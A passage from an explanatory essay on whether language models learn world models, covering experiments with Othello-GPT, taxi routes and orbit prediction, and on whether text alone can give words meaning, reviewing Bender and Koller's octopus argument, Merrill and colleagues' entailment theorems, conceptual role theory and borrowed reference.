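Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections, added real streets wherever a route was valid, and invented a street only when a route required one. The map from the model trained on random routes had streets whose directions contradicted their labels, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. For comparison, they added random errors to true routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not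 explain the model's map.

Vafa and colleagues got very different results when they applied the same tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one.

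### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to problems Kepler's description doesn't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

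They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. To test what it had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model a little further on a small set of examples from a new task and looked at how it extended them to other cases. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method doesn't read the model's activations. A model that relies on Newton's variables should treat two situations alike if their masses, relative positions and relative velocities are alike.

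They did this 100 times, each time with 100 examples of a different simple function of those variables. The model often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, it found Newton's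 law every time.

A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so the model had little reason to represent that mass, which the force formula needs. The researchers had largely allowed for this. In the solar-system test, they measured each force relative to the largest one on the same orbit, which removes the masses and leaves only the position relative to the sun. In the formula test, they gave the model two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still not Newton's law.

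Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which another kind of network did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. The data can therefore be enough if the network starts with suitable assumptions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and argues that such built-in assumptions guide which model of the world a transformer learns.

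### One board or many local rules

Researchers agree that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, but not on how the network calculates it or what this implies about its understanding of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. The post presents this collection of local rules as the more likely explanation, without ruling out that the network also learned a single compact procedure.

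One local rule is that C4 is a legal move if it is empty, B4 holds an opponent's disc and A4 holds one of the player's own. A person would learn this pattern once and apply it anywhere on the board, in any direction, but a network could store each case separately. Once the board is known, only 960 such lines of squares can make a move legal, an average of 16 for each playable square. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, which is ample room to store them all.

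A transformer also can't easily work like a person who updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. Othello-GPT has to work out the board from all the moves more or less at once. Someone replying to the LessWrong post argued that a collection of local rules may be close to the best procedure a network of this design can use.

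Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one procedure. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and increasingly often as the game went on. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a cruder rule could be good enough. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

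In their 2025 study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues also found evidence of shortcuts in a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. They gave it new tasks in which every board had a randomly chosen label of 0 or 1. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it distinguishes different boards. Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. The model scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer that learned the same tasks without first training on the games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the model rely more on the board.

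The trained model was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Its separation score was 0.46 for such boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained some of their other networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong in places but still allowed the correct legal moves. They concluded that the models keep enough of the board to find the next move, but not necessarily all of it.

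That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2024 compression score of 0.98, which requires the right continuations to the end of the game. The random labels may partly explain the conflict. A model that represents individual squares will tend to treat boards alike if they differ on only a few squares. This is a sensible way to learn most things about Othello, but it lowers the model's score for separating boards. On more natural tasks, learning to predict moves raised accuracy substantially over the untrained transformer, from 75.4% to 95.6% for telling which colour has more discs and from 85.5% to 96.5% for telling whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half.

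Later work has mostly supported the view that language models trained on Othello learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided, though either one general procedure or many local ones could still produce similar features.

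*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two views. It looks for single neurons that follow rules, and describes a network that first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. It also cites work that found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules.

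Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the network represents and uses the board with how it does so. The editing experiments show that it represents the board and uses it. Studies of its neurons examine how it gets from the moves to the board and from the board to its prediction. Many local rules can together produce a correct board, just as a person can multiply correctly from a memorised table. Unlike someone who knows the general rule, a network with separate rules for each square could not immediately play on a larger board.

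### What the successes have in common

Models trained on random games and random routes did far better than models trained on expert games and shortest routes. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the possible sequences of moves or turns. A model that has seen only shortest routes, for example, has hardly any examples of how to recover after a wrong turn.

The random datasets were also much larger, with nearly 180 times as many games for Othello and 39 times as much text for the routes. But size alone doesn't seem to explain the results. The dataset of routes with varied traffic had 14 times as much text as the dataset of shortest routes, and the model trained on it was also much larger, yet that model handled detours slightly worse. Both of these datasets consisted of efficient routes.

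The conclusion also depends on the test. In the taxi study, a probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in a model that could not recover from a single detour. The model's activations contained the car's location, but it evidently didn't use that location reliably to decide which turns were possible. Other researchers had edited the Othello board in a model's activations, but the taxi study did not edit the car's location, so it is unclear where the process broke down. The orbit study tested whether the model could apply Newton's variables to a new task after a few examples. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT would pass an equally demanding test on the rules of Othello.

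The tasks also differ in what good prediction requires. In random Othello games, almost any disc can affect a later move, so a model that loses track of the board will soon make mistakes. A model can continue an orbit using Kepler's ellipse, without calculating the force. This fits the theory of belief states, which doesn't require a predictor to describe the hidden state in a physicist's terms.

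### From small models to large language models

Othello-GPT is good evidence against the general claim that next-token prediction can produce only a record of which tokens appear together. It does not show that a large language model has an equally accurate model of chemistry or family life. Li and colleagues left open whether their results extend to natural language, and suggested first studying language models whose training text includes records of games.

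Results from ordinary text could be better or worse. People usually write for a purpose, so their text resembles championship games and efficient routes more than random ones. It covers some situations thousands of times and leaves out others that are just as possible. But people also often describe the state of things directly, whereas Othello-GPT never received a description of the board. A language model can also learn about one situation from stories, manuals and arguments that approach it in different ways.

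The 2024 taxi study also included a small test of eight large language models, using puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4's compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

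This score is also strict, because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair and one disagreement was enough to fail. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, would also score about 0.21. The result shows that GPT-4's answers depended on how the puzzle was worded, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a representation of the seats.

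The 2025 study also tested three newer models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text contained plenty about gravity. This test is much weaker than the one on the specialised transformer, because it used only five solar systems and the models could not be trained further. It still suggests that a language model can have a law in its training text and fail to apply it when the prompt does not identify the problem.

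## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Whether its token "C4" refers to a square on the board is a separate question. For ordinary words, many critics of language models care most about this connection between a word and what it refers to. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument that a model can't learn the connection from text alone.

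### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, which is what the speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can evoke, and they define understanding as retrieving i given e.

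A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. If someone says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the listener starts from the standing meaning of the name and works out that the photographer wanted her to put a hand inside her coat. C also links language to something outside it, because a standing meaning has to be something one can check against a model of the world.

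A language model's training data contain only expressions, not intents or standing meanings. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that a model trained only to predict such data can't learn M or C. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone. In the example with two coins, the record never identified the coin, yet a good predictor could infer which one it was. So the argument also needs the premise that text carries too little information about meanings for anyone to infer them. Bender and Koller assert this, and much of the later debate is about whether it is true.

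Their argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or datasets that label whether one sentence implies another. The argument may therefore not apply to current chatbots, many of which also learn from images and people's ratings of their answers.

### The octopus

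Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, so it learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the things that A and B write about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

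One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A described things in similar words. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she assumes that someone meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks. She asks how to make a weapon from them, and O can't help.

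The story supports two separate claims, that O doesn't know what the words mean and that its answers will eventually show this. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

The second claim has held up poorly. Current chatbots routinely answer practical questions of this kind, though they learned from far more than two people's messages. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep thinking of new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a predictor doesn't have to memorise replies if it can learn variables that apply to new cases, as Othello-GPT did with boards that no legal game could reach.

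The first claim doesn't depend on O's failure. O could give excellent advice about sticks and still not recognise one.

Bender and Koller also cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn more words when an adult names what they are already looking at. These findings concern how people learn a language, and don't show that a very different learner with vastly more text must learn the same way.

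### What assertions in code can reveal

Bender and Koller also give the example of a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Critics replied that published code contains tests, which state what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller answered that a learner that can recognise and interpret such tests already has some grounding, meaning a connection to something outside the text. On this view, the Karel experiment is not a counterexample, because its training texts showed the robot's grid before and after each program.

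Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined whether tests would be enough to learn meaning even for a learner that could interpret them perfectly. The learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a correct answer. After finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which can't make queries, can tell from two such representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both are valid.

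Their first theorem is a positive result for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and uses the position of the first match as the expression's representation. Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value, as "2+6" and "8" do.

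The second theorem concerns a family of languages based on Python. Each has a function, leq(), that checks whether a number n written in the program is smaller than a constant M. M can be any whole number or infinity, and it is fixed within each language but hidden from the learner. Suppose M is infinite and the learner asks whether leq() equals True for various values of n, the largest being 1,000. The answer is always yes, as it would be if M were 1,001, so the learner forms the same representations in both cases. But when n is 1,001, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the representations must fail for at least one of the two languages.

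The theorem therefore rules out a learner that succeeds on every language in this family with finitely many questions. Each language is still learnable on its own, since a learner given M in advance would succeed easily. The theorem also requires the learner to make no mistakes. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million.

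Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder. Using the theorem against text in particular is also a problem, because a learner that could run the programs and watch the results still couldn't distinguish an infinite M from a very large one after finitely many runs. The theorem mostly shows that finite evidence can't settle an infinite number of cases.

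### Recovering entailment from what people write

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) argues that text carries enough information for at least one part of meaning, entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. People usually say what they believe and avoid stating the obvious, so the order of their sentences should reflect which sentences entail which.

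The argument starts with a speaker who picks true sentences at random. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and the speaker can say "John has a cat", say "John has at least two cats", or stop. If John has two or three cats, each option has a probability of 1/3. If he has one cat, the speaker can't truthfully say "at least two", so the other two options each have a probability of 1/2.

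The probability of "at least two cats" followed by "a cat" is ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 0.056, and the probability of "at least two cats" twice is the same. In the other direction, "a cat" followed by "at least two cats" also has a probability of 0.056, but "a cat" twice has a probability of 0.118, because it can occur when John has only one. The first theorem says that, for such speakers, x entails y exactly when

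p(xy) = p(xx)

The equation correctly identifies that having two cats entails having one, and not the reverse, using only the probabilities of texts.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a text tells the listener against how much effort it takes to say. For them, if x entails y, then

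p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The right side compares saying y a second time with stopping. A repetition tells the listener nothing, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. If x entails y, then y is just as redundant after x, and the left side has the same value.

The 2022 paper claimed that the ratios match only if x entails y, but an erratum weakened this claim. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* that the ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x. Matching ratios are therefore a reliable sign of entailment only where such near-contradictions are unlikely.

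The theorem assumes that the language model's probabilities are exactly right, that all the authors are Gricean, and that their listeners take in everything they hear. Counting sentences in a real text wouldn't give probabilities close to the right ones. Merrill and colleagues estimate that reliable counts for four-word sentences would require about 10^10 training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and that each extra word multiplies this by 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10^17. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make its estimates of p(yy) accurate.

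### The test on real language models

The 2024 study tested the equation on GPT-2, several Llama models and others, using datasets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The researchers subtracted the logarithm of the right side from the logarithm of the left. According to the theory, this difference should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't.

On all the general collections, the scores distinguished the two groups better than chance, but in the wrong direction, with higher scores for pairs with entailment. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better, and for one model it improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. For sentences that differ in "and" or "or", the original direction worked better.

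The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. The researchers looked for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. These made up 0.24% of the sentences they checked from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news stories, but they estimate that a Gricean speaker would produce at most about 0.005%. Of the examples they classified, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant review describes watery oysters at length and ends "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Merrill and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to state a conclusion after explaining it because the explanation makes it easier to take in. This idea isn't yet detailed enough to predict when the rule reverses.

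These results don't confirm the theorem, because the researchers chose the direction of the test after seeing the data. They do show that the probabilities of whole sentences carry some information about entailment, though it is less certain how much of that information reflects meaning. The reversed test beat a comparison based on sentence length, but entailed sentences may also share more words or topics with the sentence before them, and a model could use this overlap without tracking entailment.

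Even a perfect test for entailment would reveal only a relation between sentences. It could show that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" without connecting either sentence to John or to any cat.

### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and defend conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it, and people easily understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both terms without knowing that, so their meanings can't consist of the planet alone.

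Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and a country could sell stamps that exist only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it to have a letter delivered. The concept therefore depends on others, such as payment and delivery. People who start paying by credit card know at once that they can buy stamps that way.

On this view, O lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, but has others. Piantadosi and Hill compare O to people who knew about water before anyone discovered it was H₂O. They accept that reference matters for some words and treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. They also argue that a model's training objective can't settle what its words mean, because one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

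Piantadosi and Hill think a model could learn these roles from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes them. The comparison is less encouraging than it was in 2022, because the transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted them well without learning Newton's law.

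A more basic objection is that relations between words must eventually connect to something other than words. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the corresponding problem for language models the vector grounding problem, since these models work with lists of numbers instead of symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) uses the term "relational grounding" for the part of a word's meaning that comes from its relations to other words. Text can plainly supply some relational grounding, and the dispute is about the rest of a word's meaning.

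*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories of meaning based on inference need some contact with the world, because part of knowing how to use "this is a cat" is saying it when one sees a cat and acting accordingly afterwards. Piantadosi and Hill could agree, since they count appearance as part of a concept's role. If so, a model trained only on text learns only part of the role of almost every concrete word, and their disagreement with Bender and Koller is partly about whether to call that part "meaning".

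### Colours and the problem of the rotated circle

If text gives a model the right relations between words, these should match the relations between the things the words refer to. Colour is a convenient test because researchers can measure how similar two colours look. According to Piantadosi and Hill, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained on text recovers key features of the geometry of colour. They also cite a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models, given a few examples connecting words to a non-linguistic setting, could align the rest of their structure with it.

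A hypothetical case shows why a few examples can make such a difference. Suppose twelve colours are evenly spaced around a circle, and a model has learned to arrange the twelve colour words in a circle with exactly the same distances. The circle of words can be rotated to any of twelve positions and flipped over in each, so there are 24 ways to lay it over the circle of colours that preserve every distance. In one of them "red" names red, while in another it names green and every other word has shifted by the same amount.

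Suppose a model has learned from text how colour words are arranged around a colour wheel, but not which colour each word names. Showing it which colour is called "red" leaves two possible arrangements, the correct one and its mirror image. A second example will usually show which is correct, but not if it is the colour directly opposite red. So text can supply nearly all the information needed to name the colours and still leave every name undetermined. Both sides can accept this, because the structure came from text, as Piantadosi and Hill would expect, and the examples that fixed the names came from outside it, as Bender and Koller require.

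Real colours aren't evenly spaced, so only one arrangement may fit well. The same is true of vocabularies. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that aligned word vectors from different languages and translated between them without a dictionary, by finding how the two sets of vectors fit together. Bender and Koller knew of such work but concluded that accurate translation might not require understanding.

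Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, that models trained on text and models trained on images converge on similar representations, though other researchers have since challenged this. If the representations matched closely enough, they would undermine one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on large amounts of English text and many photographs, but with no information about which words go with which pictures. They say it couldn't answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" With a close enough match, the system might be able to work out the pairing in the same way as the translation programs do.

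But the system would still need the photographs. A model with only text has nothing to match its structure against. When researchers compare its colour words with measurements of colour, they supply the second structure and decide that the best fit is the right one.

A model's relational structure can also move closer to human judgments without any new contact with the world. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, trained language models to predict any of a set of synonyms instead of one exact word. If the next word is "placed" and a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "put" 0.15 and "attached" 0.10, the usual loss counts only the 0.20, while theirs counts the total of 0.45. The synonyms came from the models' own predictions. After this training, the models' sentence-similarity scores agreed better with people's ratings. The training improved the models'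 relational structure but did not affect what the words refer to.

### Why relations alone don't fix reference

Even a rich set of relations between words can leave more than one possible interpretation. A model that has learned the sentences "red is the colour of blood" and "green is the colour of grass" can rule out the rotated circle only if "blood" already refers to blood. If "blood" referred to grass and "grass" to blood, both sentences would still be true with the meanings of "red" and "green" swapped.

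The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general version of this argument famous. Given any interpretation that makes a body of text true, we can swap the things that the words stand for and adjust the interpretation of every other word to match. All the sentences stay true, and every entailment between them still holds. The method of Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen can't detect such a swap either. They prove that the probabilities of texts can reveal any relation between meanings that affects what people write, but the swap changes no relation between meanings.

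The argument also applies to people if all they have is a set of relations between words. Since people do refer to things, something else must help determine what their words refer to. Candidates include perception, action and the causes of a person's use of a word.

*Agentic Large Language Models* recounts Pavlick's argument that researchers should study language models' representations, rather than rely on thought experiments, to settle whether the models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This seems right for questions of structure. But if reference depends partly on where a word came from or what a system is connected to, examining the activations alone can't settle questions of reference.

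### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the assumption that training text, because it consists only of form, is cut off from the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They accept that a language model receives only strings of text, but point out that these strings have histories. People wrote "coconut" because of coconuts, and this may be enough to connect the model's word to them.

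*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* retells an example in which Lucy has picked up the name "Peano" from other people. She has never met the mathematician, and the only thing she believes about him is false. She can still use the name to refer to him because the people she learned it from used it that way. If Lucy needs neither contact with Peano nor a true belief about him, it is hard to see why a language model would need either.

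Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the objection that Lucy can borrow a name only if she intends to use it for the same person as the people she got it from, and that a language model may have no such intention. A random generator of letters might print "Peano" without referring to anyone. The force of the objection depends largely on what counts as an intention. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably do some implicit planning as they write, and say the models' words express intentions in the sense that they come from internal representations with conceptual roles.

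Externalism also claims less than it may seem to. Lucy's case shows that someone can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it. If the argument works, O's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but O still couldn't find one or help A with the bear. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what an expression means in a language from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Borrowed reference would give a model's words the first kind of meaning, but Bender and Koller define understanding in terms of the second. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* adds that the history of a model's training data may explain how its words connect to earlier human uses, but does not fully describe the model's reference.

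### What king and queen can show

The king and queen result is limited evidence of meaning for a conceptual role theorist, because the way *queen* relates to *king*, *man* and *woman* is one part of the word's role. Piantadosi and Hill themselves cite the word analogies among studies of how vectors relate to each other.

Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, connects the result to a theory of meaning based on Gottlob Frege's work, in which two expressions have the same meaning if swapping one for the other never changes whether a sentence is true. Skip-gram does something similar when it compares words by the contexts they occur in, although its training data doesn't mark which sentences are true. Musil assumes that most sentences in the training text are true, since a text full of claims that cats can fly would produce a poor vector for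 "cats".

He also suggests that skip-gram did better than CBOW on semantic questions because it learns a word from its whole context, as Frege's approach requires, whereas CBOW treats single words as basic. This explanation is doubtful, because CBOW matched skip-gram on analogies once İrsoy and colleagues corrected its code.

A conceptual role involves more than a position among other words. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the symbol AND, which means logical conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. By the same standard, someone who has the concept of a queen can infer from "Anne is a queen" that Anne is a woman and probably has subjects. Word2vec's vectors don't combine with anything to produce such conclusions. GPT-2's step from a country to its capital comes closer to a conceptual role, because the model uses the relation to produce its answer.

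The offset can't show what the words refer to. In the earlier example with four words, the second number in each vector was negative for *man* and *king* and positive for *woman* and *queen*. Reversing its sign in all four vectors swaps the positions of *king* and *queen* and of *man* and *woman*. The distances between words stay the same and the analogy still works, so nothing in the arrangement shows which side is female. A larger vocabulary removes this symmetry, because *beard* goes with *man* and *king*, but using that to identify the male side requires already knowing what a beard is.

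If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "queen" in a model's output may refer to queens because of how the people who wrote the training text used it. Their explanation doesn't rely on the vector offset, so "queen" could refer to queens even if the analogy failed. If reference instead requires perception or intention, a more accurate offset wouldn't provide either.
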